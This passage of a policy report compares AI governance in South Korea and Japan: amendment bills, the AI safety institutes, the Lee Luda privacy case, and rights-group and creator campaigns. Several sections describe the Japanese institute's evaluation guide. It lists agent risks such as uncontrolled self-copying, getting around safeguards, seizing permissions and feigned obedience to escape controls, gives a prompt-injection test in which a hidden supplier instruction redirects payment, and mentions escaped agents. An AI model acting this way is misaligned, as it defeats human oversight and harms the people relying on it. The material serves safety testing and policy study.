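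This would make loan applicants' protection depend on where their bank got its software. A bank that built its service on an American model would have to explain its decisions, while a competitor with a home-made system might not. Applicants would have no way to tell which kind of system a bank used.

*사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (박, 2026) reports that the Federation of Korean Industries, a business group, asked in October for 19 changes to the law and complained that AI for a company's own use comes under the same rules as AI for outside customers. The federation thinks the Act covers too much internal AI, while Kang fears that people will read it as covering too little. A clearer definition would resolve the uncertainty behind both complaints, but legislators would still have to decide whether an applicant's interest outweighs the company's.

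Other cases are just as unclear. Kang asked whether the category includes AI that sets insurance premiums, trades shares automatically or makes personnel decisions after hiring. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that could harm consumers even if they aren't high-impact under the law.

At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, said that when an AI agent takes many steps in a short time, it is difficult to find out which step went wrong and who is responsible. Jeong said that the Act does not deal adequately with compensation for victims, and suggested that legislators consider how to connect the Act to existing liability law and insurance. This gap matters to both ethics and safety advocates, because a person wrongly refused a loan and the victim of an agent's mistake would both have to seek a remedy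 outside the Act.

### The amendment bills of summer 2026

Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) summarises their main proposals.

| Subject | Lead sponsor | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | Let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety |
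| AI agents | Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | Make businesses limit an agent's powers in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems |
| Public bodies | Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | Require security reviews, access controls and protection against data leaks |
| Workers | Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | Treat AI as high-impact if it strongly influences job placement, work allocation or personnel management |
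| Children | Not named | Include children and teenagers among the vulnerable groups for whom the state must plan protection |
| Training data | Lee Hun-gi, Democratic Party | State that developers may use training data that are not personal information |
| Labels for edited images | Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | Exempt simple editing, such as colour correction |
| Who must label | Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | Have developers add machine-readable marks and service providers add marks that people can notice |

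Kim Sung-won's bill addresses a weakness in Article 32. The bill's sponsors argue that the Act has only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate system for managing dangerous models or the cyberattacks they make possible. The bill would let the state designate a model because of the danger it poses, so a developer whose model is below the compute threshold might still be supervised.

The Act names hiring but omits other decisions that employers can use AI to make, such as assigning shifts and deliveries or choosing whom to promote. Jeon's bill addresses this gap and would cover both regular employees and people who provide labour without being regular employees.

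Both proposals would add duties to the same law, so a rivalry between ethics and safety advocates could show up here, but there is little sign of one in the reporting. The sponsors come from parties far apart on the political spectrum, but they have proposed changes to different parts of the Act, and neither seems to have asked colleagues to reject the other's bill. Legislators could pass both, or merge them with the other bills as they merged the original 19. This evidence is limited because the sponsors are politicians with many other interests, and advocacy groups may press harder once the committee begins to choose between bills.

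By 7 August, seven of the bills had reached the Assembly's science and broadcasting committee, and two were still open for public comment. In late September, committee members were still considering a bill to divide labelling duties. None of the nine appears to have become law by early December.

The government has since made it harder to justify new duties for companies. On 6 November the presidential council adopted a framework for AI legislation, after counting 477 AI-related bills in the 29 months since the current Assembly opened, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. Under the framework, 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before they propose new ones, and clarify companies' present duties rather than add to them. The main exception is defence and national security, where the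 council wants to consider a separate law because the Act does not apply.

The council did promise quick legislation where misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it. At the same meeting, it set up a task force on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The task force has until June 2027 to find ten additions to the national plan.

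The council's test favours neither camp. Kim's supporters would need to show that a model poses a real threat to public safety and that Article 32 is inadequate, while Jeon's would need to show that the threat to workers' rights is real and that the present list of high-impact uses is inadequate. For now, both groups have more reason to argue with the government, which is reluctant to add duties, than with each other.

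## What the Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes do

Officials need to know what an AI model does before they can order a company to make it safer. Japan and South Korea each founded an AI safety institute in 2024 that could find this out. But by spring 2026, Japan's institute, J-AISI, had mainly produced guides and tools that companies use to test their own systems. The AI Basic Act provides for South Korea's institute, K-AISI, but companies must submit their safety reports to the science ministry, MSIT.

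### Two institutes founded in 2024

J-AISI opened in February 2024. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), the institute traces its origin to the Hiroshima Process. In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), Japan's Cabinet Office gives more weight to Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023. After that summit, Britain and the United States created safety institutes, and Prime Minister Kishida ordered a Japanese one.

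Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations jointly founded the Japan AI Safety Institute, according to its *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Its secretariat is within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that METI and the Digital Agency oversee, according to the institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (2026). The director, Akiko Murakami, is also a managing executive officer and group chief data officer at the insurer SOMPO Holdings.

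J-AISI is small compared with the British institute. According to the Cabinet Office, it had 31 staff in April 2026, including people who also work for IPA or the research institute RIKEN, and a supplementary budget of 380 million yen for fiscal 2024. The Cabinet Office put the British institute's staff at more than 200 and its initial funding at £100 million, or about 20 billion yen.

K-AISI opened in November 2024, six months after South Korea and Britain hosted the AI Seoul Summit and a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which gave the institute its legal basis. According to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), the Act calls on MSIT to establish, designate or operate an institute to study AI safety risks and work on cooperation.

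The Seoul summit also influenced J-AISI's main publication, a guide to evaluating AI safety. One of its sources was an interim report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI that an international group of scientists had prepared for the summit.

### The twelve test areas in J-AISI's guide

J-AISI first published its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* in September 2024. The second edition (2025) added checks for systems that handle images, and the third (July 2026) added AI agents. The institute took its broad definition of AI safety from MIC and METI's AI Guidelines for Business, so the guide covered everyday harms from the start.

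The current edition has ten general test areas and two for agents only. The last column sorts them by the harms they mainly address.

| Test area | Example of what a tester checks | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | The system refuses to help with cyberattacks, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, and does not produce discriminatory abuse | Severe misuse; everyday |
| False information and manipulation | Users can tell that they are reading AI output, and it does not steer them against their interests | Everyday |
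| Fairness and inclusion | Answers stay the same where a person's background should make no difference | Everyday |
| High-risk and unintended use | Unexpected requests do not lead to harmful output, and an agent stays within its assigned role | Everyday; loss of control |
| Privacy | Nobody can identify a person in the training data by combining several answers | Everyday |
| Security | The system resists malicious instructions hidden in its input and refuses to write harmful code | Severe misuse; everyday |
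| Explainability | Users can see the grounds for an answer, and staff can detect when an agent's goal changes | Everyday; loss of control |
| Robustness | Answers stay stable despite typing errors or garbled text | Everyday |
| Data quality | The data are accurate and not skewed by race, sex or age | Everyday |
| Verifiability | Logs and documentation let a tester examine the other areas | All three |
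| Autonomous behaviour | Staff can notice an agent drifting from its goal, and stop it | Loss of control |
| Interaction with outside systems | An agent cannot bypass the safety devices on a machine it operates | Loss of control |

Ten of the twelve areas deal at least partly with everyday harms, five with loss of control and three with severe misuse, so J-AISI has not made catastrophic risk its main subject. These counts depend on how one reads the categories, and they don't measure how thoroughly a company will test each area.

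The checks for severe misuse are also fairly basic. For example, a tester asks for information that could help someone build a biological weapon and sees whether the system refuses. This measures the safeguard, not the underlying ability. A model that refuses may still be able to produce the answer, and a determined user may find a way to get it. J-AISI covers such deliberate attacks in a separate guide to red-teaming. None of the checks has a pass mark, so each company decides which score is good enough.

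J-AISI has given more thought to controlling agents. To revise the guide, it collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents. An appendix lists behaviours that also worry English-speaking safety advocates, including agents copying themselves until nobody can control their number, getting around safeguards, taking over permissions, and pretending to be obedient to escape a safety mechanism.

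The guide divides protections against these risks into prevention, observation and control. Suppose a supermarket chain wants an agent to order its stock. The developer would first limit the agent to the stock database and approved suppliers. Testers might then use a realistic test environment to send the agent a supplier's message containing a hidden instruction to send money elsewhere. They would check whether the logs and alarms reveal the change of goal, and whether an employee can stop the agent before it pays.

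J-AISI suggests that developers should be able to read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes as it works. It notes that some people argue against keeping this text, also on safety grounds, and proposes that companies could encrypt it and decrypt it only if something goes wrong.

These are safeguards for a company's own system. J-AISI limited the guide mainly to effects on users and on outside systems the AI can reach, and largely excluded effects on the rest of society. Testers can easily use the guide to assess an agent that empties a shop's bank account, but would find it harder to assess many agents disrupting an economy together. The limit also affects ethics, because a tester can find that one recruitment tool treats women unfairly without learning what happens when most employers in a city use it.

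Developers and providers normally run the tests themselves. J-AISI recommends that they repeat the tests, and says that experts outside the project or independent firms can make the results more objective. It does not ask companies to send it the results.

### Joint tests and borrowed tools

J-AISI has begun to turn the guide into software. In September 2025 it released an open-source tool with test questions and data, according to its annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026). About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements. In January 2026 the institute and Japanese security companies took part in a red-teaming competition in Singapore.

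Its best-known tests are those of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024. Japan led the network's work on joint testing. The second exercise covered how to evaluate models in different languages, and the network published reports on the second and third exercises at its Vancouver meeting in July 2025. Testing across languages helps companies in Japan, which need to know whether safeguards work in Japanese. Murakami said in 2024 that most Japanese users find English-language tools hard to accept.

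The network has since changed its emphasis, and in December 2025 its members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with a reference to measurement and evaluation. In February 2026 they published a document on where they agree about AI evaluation and which questions remain open. Shared methods should help small institutes, which can't develop every test alone.

J-AISI took part in joint exercises but still could not evaluate advanced models by itself. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, so it produced only safety guides for companies. The Cabinet Office gave two examples of the institute's reliance on others. The National Institute of Informatics had created a dataset for making Japanese model output safer, which J-AISI then supplied to other countries under its own name. J-AISI had also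 paid NEC and other contractors to develop an automatic testing tool.

"Only guides" is a little unfair, since J-AISI had also released that tool and worked on international standards. The Cabinet Office's more serious criticism was that J-AISI had not examined models for deliberate malfunctions, attempts to manipulate people's opinions, or backdoors (hidden ways into a system). METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) likewise blamed a weak budget and too few staff for the institute's limited ability to work on safety and security.

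### What developers can keep from the institutes

J-AISI has no power of its own to require developers to hand over model weights, training data, internal test results or accident reports, or to require them to let its staff test a model before release. The government can make inquiries under the AI Promotion Act, but companies can refuse without penalty. Japan's draft amendment would create a duty to answer official requests, but J-AISI's role is still undefined.

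For now J-AISI depends on agreements with AI companies. On 29 October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic to share information on evaluation, develop tests of models' abilities and risks, and discuss future technology. The Cabinet Office's summary of the memorandum mentions no right to early access to models, but it describes the American institute as having agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for testing before release. J-AISI hopes to test new products from companies that have signed memorandums with it, but its access would still depend on their consent.

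In South Korea, a company with a sufficiently large model must report its risk management to MSIT under the Act's safety article, and the ministry can fine a company that disobeys an order to correct a breach. The Act gives these powers to MSIT and not to K-AISI, whose task Lee describes as research, analysis and cooperation. K-AISI therefore can't compel disclosure itself, but it is backed by a ministry that can demand at least some information. J-AISI does not yet have such backing. If MSIT shares what it receives, K-AISI could learn more about the largest models than it could on its own.

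Access to a developer's records matters to both ethics and safety advocates. Without it, an institute may be unable to check why a recruitment model rejects certain applicants, or whether the company saw signs of dangerous behaviour in its own tests.

### Plans to enlarge J-AISI

Japanese politicians began to treat the institute's size as a problem in late 2025. On 19 December an LDP subcommittee called for 60 staff as a first step, with secondments from every ministry and salaries above civil service levels. It also wanted the world's AI developers to have J-AISI test their most advanced models before release. The same day, Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people, on a par with Britain's institute, though the British were by then aiming for 300.

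The Cabinet Office's April 2026 plan is more gradual, with 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. The government had already set aside 8.8 billion yen in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, about 23 times the previous year's figure. The money is for testing Japanese-language output, checking agents, studying robots that work alongside people, and preparing to evaluate advanced models before release.

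Officials also wanted about 13 people on loan from ministries. Five would work on data quality, certification, and guidelines for fields such as health care, finance and education. Three would work on AI security and national security, three on administration, one on relations with foreign institutes, and one on surveys of how people develop and use AI, including improper uses. These posts were still under discussion, but they suggest that neither everyday harms nor security would dominate the institute's work.

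J-AISI's planned work for the next few years is just as mixed. One entry on the Cabinet Office's roadmap groups evaluations of chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. J-AISI would also help officials who investigate violations of people's rights, including discrimination in education and hiring. In the roadmap, the Cabinet Office seems to expect AGI to be in use by about fiscal 2028, but the evaluation entry does not list loss of control as a subject.

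ITIF has proposed that South Korea's K-AISI test deployed systems, which would also expand the institute's role. Lee reports that the Act's critics make a related complaint, that it requires companies to produce assessments and documents with little regard for whether the resulting system is safe. Published tests by K-AISI would answer part of that complaint, but the institute would need more technical staff to do them well.

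### Whether a shared institute prevents competition

J-AISI gives ethics and safety advocates some reason to cooperate. Both would benefit from better logs, outside testers and more staff with technical skills. An advocate for victims of deepfakes doesn't need to oppose work on biological weapons risks if the same growing budget pays for both. The guide also makes it harder to treat the two concerns as work for separate professions, since one tester may check a chatbot for both racist abuse and help with terrorism.

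Sharing an institute could help keep the rivalry between ethics and safety advocates weak, but it is unlikely to be the original reason the rivalry is weak. Japanese committees were already combining the two concerns in 2016, eight years before J-AISI opened. A shared institute may also stop covering both concerns equally. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and, according to the Cabinet Office, shifted its focus towards cyberattacks, chemical attacks and crime. If Japan's institute expanded in the same direction, researchers who study discrimination would have a reason to object that resources had moved from their work to catastrophic risk.

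A less favourable view is that J-AISI exists mainly to help companies adopt AI and gives neither concern its full attention. Its official purpose supports this view. Murakami (村上) wrote in *AISIの活動紹介* (2026), slides for a talk in May, that the institute aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. *AISIへの期待* (齊藤, 2026), which sets out what the Cabinet Office expects of J-AISI, begins with Japan's low use of AI, citing a survey in which 27% of people there had used generative AI, compared with 70% in the United States.

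At a Japan Economic Foundation roundtable in April 2024, Murakami said that "not using AI may in itself be a risk" for companies and individuals. She preferred guidelines to a law because officials can update them faster. She compared guidelines to guardrails, saying that companies can use AI with less fear when they know where the danger begins.

Her argument is reasonable for many everyday harms. A hospital that follows the guide may discover that its system leaks patients' records, and fixing the fault will probably both protect patients and make the hospital more confident in using AI. The argument is weaker when safety would mean not releasing a product. An institute that promotes adoption has less reason to recommend this, and J-AISI could not enforce it anyway. Murakami's post at SOMPO raises some doubt about the government's description of J-AISI as a neutral third party, though it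 does not prove bias.

The evidence from J-AISI's first two years better supports the less favourable view. The institute helped companies look for both kinds of harm, but it did not investigate individual cases of discrimination or independently test the most capable models. However, the Cabinet Office attributed this to a lack of people and money, and an institute with 31 staff would also have struggled if it had been devoted to only one of the two concerns.

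It is too early to say the same of K-AISI. Japan's Cabinet Office groups South Korea with Singapore and Canada as countries that rely on open-source software and researchers to produce practical guidance, which suggests a similar interest in adoption. But this is a Japanese official's label for a national strategy, so it is weak evidence of how K-AISI divides its time between discrimination, weapons and loss of control.

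## What the public disputes over AI have been about

In South Korea, rights groups have fought companies and the science ministry over personal data, automated decisions and the AI Basic Act. In Japan, artists, voice actors and newspapers have objected to AI companies' use of their work. Some of these disputes were bitter, but almost no one involved complained that concern about catastrophic risk was drawing attention away from present harms, or the reverse.

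### The Lee Luda chatbot

In December 2020 the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda (이루다), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old university student. More than 750,000 people used it on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. Users complained of racist, homophobic and ableist replies, and the company suspended the service about three weeks after launch.

Scatter Lab had built the chatbot from private conversations, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* explains. Two other Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love, collected users' messages from KakaoTalk, a popular messaging service. The company trained its model on about 9.4 billion of these messages from 600,000 people, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. It also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties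 into a database from which Lee Luda picked its replies, so users could receive sentences that real women had written in private conversations.

The Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January 2021 and announced on 28 April that it had found eight violations of the privacy law. The terms of the two apps had mentioned "new service development", but the regulator ruled that people who logged in under this clause had not consented to a chatbot they could not have foreseen. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists other violations, including collecting children's data without a guardian's consent, processing information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and keeping the data of users who had left.

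The regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or roughly 172 won (15 US cents) for each person whose messages the company used. It was the first time the regulator had penalised an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered Scatter Lab to pay up to 400,000 won to each user who had sued. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the judges rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised people's identities and that training the model was scientific research. The law firm lists the judgment as under appeal.

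The violations the regulator found concerned personal data, not the abusive replies that had started the scandal. The Institute for Digital Rights, a Seoul research and campaign group, complained to the National Human Rights Commission, which dismissed the complaint because Lee Luda was not a human being. Chang Yeo-kyung, the institute's executive director, recalls this in *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (김성이, 2026), an interview in a Korean journal of health equity. She says the case drew the institute into AI policy, and that the institute then pressed the commission until it took a position on AI.

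She also recalls that the privacy regulator asked Scatter Lab how many of the people in its data were under 14, and the company replied that it kept no record. She argues from this that the law should require companies to document their systems, because a regulator cannot judge what they have not recorded. English-speaking safety advocates want similar records, but to find out what a developer knew about a dangerous model.

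In this dispute, users and rights groups opposed a company. The regulator's chair said that even experts had disagreed, but their disagreement was about how privacy law applied to AI, not whether privacy mattered more than some other danger. The case is weak evidence about the ethics–safety rivalry, though, because it came two years before the pause letter brought warnings of catastrophe to a wide public.

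### Who opposed the AI Basic Act

The next big dispute was about legislation. Rights groups had opposed a clause in an earlier AI bill that would have let companies introduce AI first, with regulation to follow. That bill lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Chang says the groups spent the summer drafting their own bill for the new Assembly, but by August legislators had already introduced 19, most of them from members of the subcommittee that would review them. Many differed by only a clause or two. Chang thinks this was a lobbying tactic that industry had used before with an insurance bill, but her only evidence is the resemblance.

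The Assembly passed the merged bill on 26 December 2024, 23 days after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and 12 days after it impeached him. Oh Byung-il, president of the Korean digital rights group Jinbonet, argued in a piece for APC, an international network of such groups, that only civil society organisations had criticised the bill. He wrote that the governing and opposition parties had both taken the companies' side, and that the review subcommittee had considered the bill at only two meetings.

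Oh was one of the critics himself, and his claim needs some qualification. Park reported in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation* that the human rights commission, a state body, had asked the Assembly as early as 2020 to put protections into a law promoting AI. Companies also disliked parts of the Act, because they thought it too strict. Even so, Oh's description of the Assembly is plausible, since legislators who could agree on very little that December agreed on AI.

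The groups wanted a law quickly, Oh wrote, because employers were already screening applicants with AI and the police had tested cameras meant to predict crime. They won some concessions. Chang lists the removal of the "introduce first" clause, the article on impact assessments, and the Act's definition of "affected persons".

### What the rights groups wanted changed

Their first complaint is that the Act bans nothing. In *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025), Oh contrasts it with the EU's law, which he says forbids facial recognition in public places, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The article gives the example of Hyundai Steel, which critics accused of monitoring workers when it put robotic patrol dogs into its Dangjin plant in August 2025. Under the ministry's draft rules, the robots would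 probably not even have counted as high-impact AI.

A second complaint is that the law defines affected persons but gives them no remedy. In Chang's example, a global company such as Microsoft develops a general model, a Korean company such as KT adapts it, and a hospital buys the result to help decide who needs surgery. On her reading of the ministry's rules, KT has duties but the hospital is only a "user", so a misdiagnosed patient cannot make the hospital explain the diagnosis. She says something similar has already happened in recruitment, where a public body was asked to explain a rejection and replied only that its supplier's system had given the applicant a B.

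This reading seems to conflict with the view that a bank has duties when it builds a loan service on another firm's model. The difference may be whether the institution builds a service or buys a finished tool, and the patient or applicant cannot tell which it did.

The groups worry that the draft decree would let the intelligence chief, the defence minister and the police chief each decide how far the defence exemption extends, by designating AI as outside the Act. Fifteen organisations, including two unions, a consumer group and a committee of the human rights lawyers' association Minbyun, objected to this in a joint statement on 29 December 2025, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations*.

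On 21 December, the human rights commission recommended eight changes to the decree. It wanted the presidential AI council to review each defence exemption, because "the most serious human rights violations", including loss of life, are likely with military AI. It asked for explicit protection for job applicants, patients and borrowers. It wanted companies to keep records for ten years instead of five, and human rights experts to sit on the council alongside engineers and business people.

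One of the eight bears directly on the rivalry. The commission asked the ministry to lower the threshold for the Act's safety duty on large models from 10²⁶ computing operations to 10²⁵, because no system in South Korea had reached the higher figure. The change would have extended the duty to a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, but the ministry kept the threshold at 10²⁶.

The demand is evidence against a rivalry, because rights groups that thought rules for the most powerful models were a distraction would have had no reason to ask for more of them. The groups endorsed both the lower threshold and protection for job applicants in the same statement. They seem to have supported the lower threshold because rules that covered no models would protect nobody, rather than because they feared a catastrophe.

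### What industry wanted instead

Companies and their associations were the groups' real opponents. In October 2025 BSA, which represents large software companies, told the ministry that industry feared the Act's duties would hinder innovation and discourage investment. Lim Jung-wook of the Startup Alliance complained that founders still did not know key details when the law took effect. "Why do we have to be the first to do this?" he asked in Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). Macao News' *Disagreements emerge over South Korea’s ‘world-first’ AI law* (2026) reports that some also thought the law unfair because it covers every Korean company but only the largest foreign ones.

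Some legislators wanted to go further and suspend part of the Act. The human rights commission wrote to the Speaker urging caution about a bill that would have lifted some of companies' duties, as MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025) reported that September. The duties took effect on schedule, but the ministry was considering a longer grace period for fines. President Lee Jae Myung partly sided with the start-ups, telling officials to listen to their concerns.

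The two sides did agree that the ministry had muddled its definitions. The American technology trade group CCIA (2025) asked it to separate developers from businesses that put AI into their own services, and to reserve the word "user" for the person who ultimately receives the product. A hospital would then no longer count as a mere user, which Chang also wants. CCIA presumably wanted mainly to relieve developers of duties it thought belonged to their customers. The change would still not have satisfied the rights groups, because a recruitment tool affects job applicants who never use it.

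When the Act came into force, the government believed that only fully autonomous vehicles currently met the test for high-impact AI, according to Kim in *South Korea enforces world's first comprehensive AI law*. This gave companies some reason for comfort, but for the rights groups it confirmed that the Act's strictest duties applied to almost nothing an applicant or patient was likely to encounter.

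### The Korean campaigns of 2026

The dispute soon extended to the national AI plan. In early January, 17 organisations, including the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions and several women's groups, submitted joint comments on the draft. They objected in a press notice that the government wanted to let AI companies use personal information in its original form. MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026) adds that they thought the draft neglected AI's risks and companies' accountability.

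On 13 January, 16 groups representing writers, artists and other creators demanded that the government withdraw the plan. Kim reports that they accused the government of "taking the lead in removing legal barriers" so that companies could use copyrighted work without permission and almost for free.

A wider coalition of digital rights, women's and environmental organisations, usually known as AI Civil Action, formed in late March. Chang describes its work in *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1. Who Does Technology Control?)* (2026), an interview for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation. The coalition wants the government to treat AI as social policy, not only as industrial policy.

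Chang's best example is care for old people. The national plan proposes robots for people who receive care at home, partly because nursing homes cost the state more. Chang asks whether the robots would improve anyone's care. She thinks this question went unanswered because the health ministry had little influence over the plan. In her January interview, she mentions an official who expected that the robots would not understand the strong dialects of old people in the countryside, but felt unable to say so publicly.

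A law on data centres annoyed the coalition for a similar reason. The Assembly's science committee handled the bill without consulting the committees responsible for the environment, and AI Civil Action learned of it only after the science committee had finished with it. It sent in objections, but the Assembly passed the bill within days. Separately, when Hyundai workers raised concerns about the company's plan to bring humanoid robots into its factories, President Lee publicly criticised their union.

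The government has made at least one concession on participation. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, it proposed in May 2026 to expand the list of groups that must have a say in AI policy because they have difficulty using AI. The list would include job seekers, farmers and women returning to work. This would give a voice to people who lack access to AI, but not necessarily to people harmed by it. Someone wrongly rejected by a recruitment system may have no trouble using AI, and would qualify only as a job seeker.

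### Whether Korean rights groups discuss catastrophe

Much of this looks like one side of the English-language dispute. South Korean organisations work on AI's present harms, criticise powerful people by name and make specific demands on a law. Oh's article, the joint statement of December 2025, Chang's January interview and the first part of her interview with the foundation blame the science ministry, the companies and the Assembly. But none of them mentions extinction, biological weapons or people losing control of AI, or attacks anyone who does.

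These four texts are a small part of what the groups have published, and all of them predate OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped agents in late July 2026. They cannot show that Korean rights groups never discuss catastrophic risk, or what the groups made of that summer's incidents. But they cover the main occasions when someone who shared Gebru's objection would probably have raised it, since Oh and Chang were explaining why the law had failed people whom AI already harms. Both attributed that failure to industrial policy.

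The vocabulary also differs from that of English-speaking ethics advocates, who often contrast present harms with speculative long-term ones. Chang says people should have rights over AI's long-term effects, but her example is a call centre where automation makes staff work at machine speed. She also warns that as care robots act more independently, it becomes harder to work out which decision went wrong and who is responsible. A safety researcher might raise much the same concern about AI agents, but with larger accidents in mind.

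In the foundation's interview, Chang calls the assumption that public participation slows down industry an "accelerationist mindset" and a serious problem. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* would unite the two camps against accelerationism, which Chang had already identified as an opponent without needing an alliance with safety advocates.

### What the Japanese public told the government

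This report describes no AI scandal in Japan comparable to Lee Luda, but what people there wanted from AI law is well documented. From 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025, the government invited comments on the draft of the interim report that preceded the AI Promotion Act. It received 4,557 comments, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. The secretariat of the government's advisers summarised them in *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025), which counts comments by the section of the draft they addressed.

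| Section of the draft | Comments from individuals | Comments from organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law and soft law | 975 | 41 |
| Main parties involved in AI | 456 | 23 |
| Transparency and proper conduct | 250 | 46 |
| Investigation of serious incidents | 92 | 25 |
| Safety evaluation and certification | 50 | 15 |
| Danger to life, systemic risk and national security | 48 | 7 |
| All sections | 4,217 | 340 |

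Individuals wrote mostly about copyright, deepfakes, false information and regulation. Many thought existing laws and guidelines were not enough and wanted penalties. They asked the government to make developers of generative AI disclose their training data, because AI was imitating work that companies had used without permission. They wanted watermarks or similar measures against defamatory deepfakes and child pornography. They also wanted rights holders to have seats among the government's advisers. One suggested that Japan should aim to be the country with the least anxiety about AI, instead of the easiest country in which to develop it.

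The 38 organisations, mostly companies or business associations, were unsurprisingly more worried about inspections and certification. As a group, they asked for light burdens, clear definitions and rules consistent with those abroad.

People who write to the government about a draft report are not typical of the public. Digital Watch's *Japan embraces AI amid cultural unease and labour pressures* describes public opinion in Japan as broadly favourable to AI, but a minority can still object strongly. The secretariat's summary shows what the respondents cared about, but the secretariat edited some of the comments and did not count how many people made each demand.

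### Creators and newspapers against AI developers

The sharpest demands came from people whose work is used to train AI. Japanese copyright law lets companies use data for analysis, which has led illustrators to call for safeguards. According to Digital Watch, surveys of illustrators and freelancers also show pressure on their incomes. None of the 38 organisations is an illustrators' association, so any illustrators who took part probably did so as individuals.

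The Nippon Anime & Film Culture Association (NAFCA), which spoke for voice actors and animators, asked the government to count people who supply training data among the main parties in AI, alongside those who develop, provide and use it. It also wanted the report to name the use of a person's voice in pornography or defamation as a major risk. Celebrities in Japan can sometimes control the commercial use of their identity through a right of publicity, but NAFCA argued that ordinary people needed a new right. It complained that other countries were regulating AI to protect their citizens while Japan was handing its citizens' rights to the world.

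The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association wanted stronger copyright protection and a requirement to disclose training data. It pointed out that EU law lets rights holders opt out of some uses of their work, and that American officials had sought a similar choice for websites whose content Google uses to answer searches. Record companies asked that developers be required to keep records of the works they used, so that rights holders could quickly find out whether theirs were among them.

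AI companies opposed much of this. Amazon urged the government to be cautious about requiring disclosure of training data, and BSA, the software group that later objected to the Korean rules, opposed any disclosure that might reveal trade secrets. One individual also complained that AI users had sent creators death threats, and another that opponents of AI were abusing businesses on social media until they stopped using AI.

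The government changed its position only slightly. It answered most comments by saying it had noted them. It added to the report that it would consider guidelines under which developers reduce harmful output, share information about risks and provide an appropriate degree of openness about training data, but it added no penalties. Creators therefore lost the main argument in 2025 to ministers and companies that wanted to promote AI.

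### The nearest thing to competition in Japan

Catastrophic risk hardly came up in the consultation. The section on danger to life, systemic risk and national security received 1.1% of individuals' comments and 2.1% of organisations'. None of the published comments in that section mentions weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. Meta asked for a scientific definition of systemic risk so that unfounded fears would not hold back AI, and one individual worried about foreign disinformation during a military crisis.

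In a comment on existing law, the Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA) said that any new legislation should concentrate on the two risks for which the draft's table listed no existing law: harmful relationships between people and AI, and the loss of control of AGI. That would have left copyright, deepfakes and discrimination to existing law.

A member of the public then suggested the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention as a law on harmful relationships, and the secretariat added it to the table. This is partly why loss of control ended up as the only risk without a law.

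JEITA's proposal fits quite well with the suspicion among English-speaking ethics advocates that companies prefer to talk about distant dangers. It would have had legislators regulate AGI, which none of JEITA's members had yet built. But JEITA argued from gaps in the law and did not claim that AGI was the more serious problem. The proposal also covered people's harmful relationships with AI, which already exist, and JEITA is an industry association with no record here of campaigning about AI catastrophe.

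No creators' group in the summary criticised JEITA for this, but the participants were writing to the government and not answering each other, so a consultation is unlikely to show such criticism. It is better evidence of competing demands. NAFCA and the newspapers wanted new duties about training data, while JEITA would have put new law elsewhere. If a campaign for AGI legislation had made JEITA's argument, this would have been a small example of the rivalry between ethics and safety advocates.

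A narrower disagreement concerned safety research. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a public laboratory, asked the government not to obstruct researchers who build badly behaved models or attack existing ones to test them. Chiteki Rieki (知的利益), a company that also wanted developers to pay a fair price for training data, objected to any special exemption for such work. It thought the authorities should enforce the law as they would for safety research on any other new technology. A company concerned about data owners' rights was therefore opposing something safety researchers wanted, but the dispute was over a legal exemption, and neither side suggested that the other was worried about the wrong danger.

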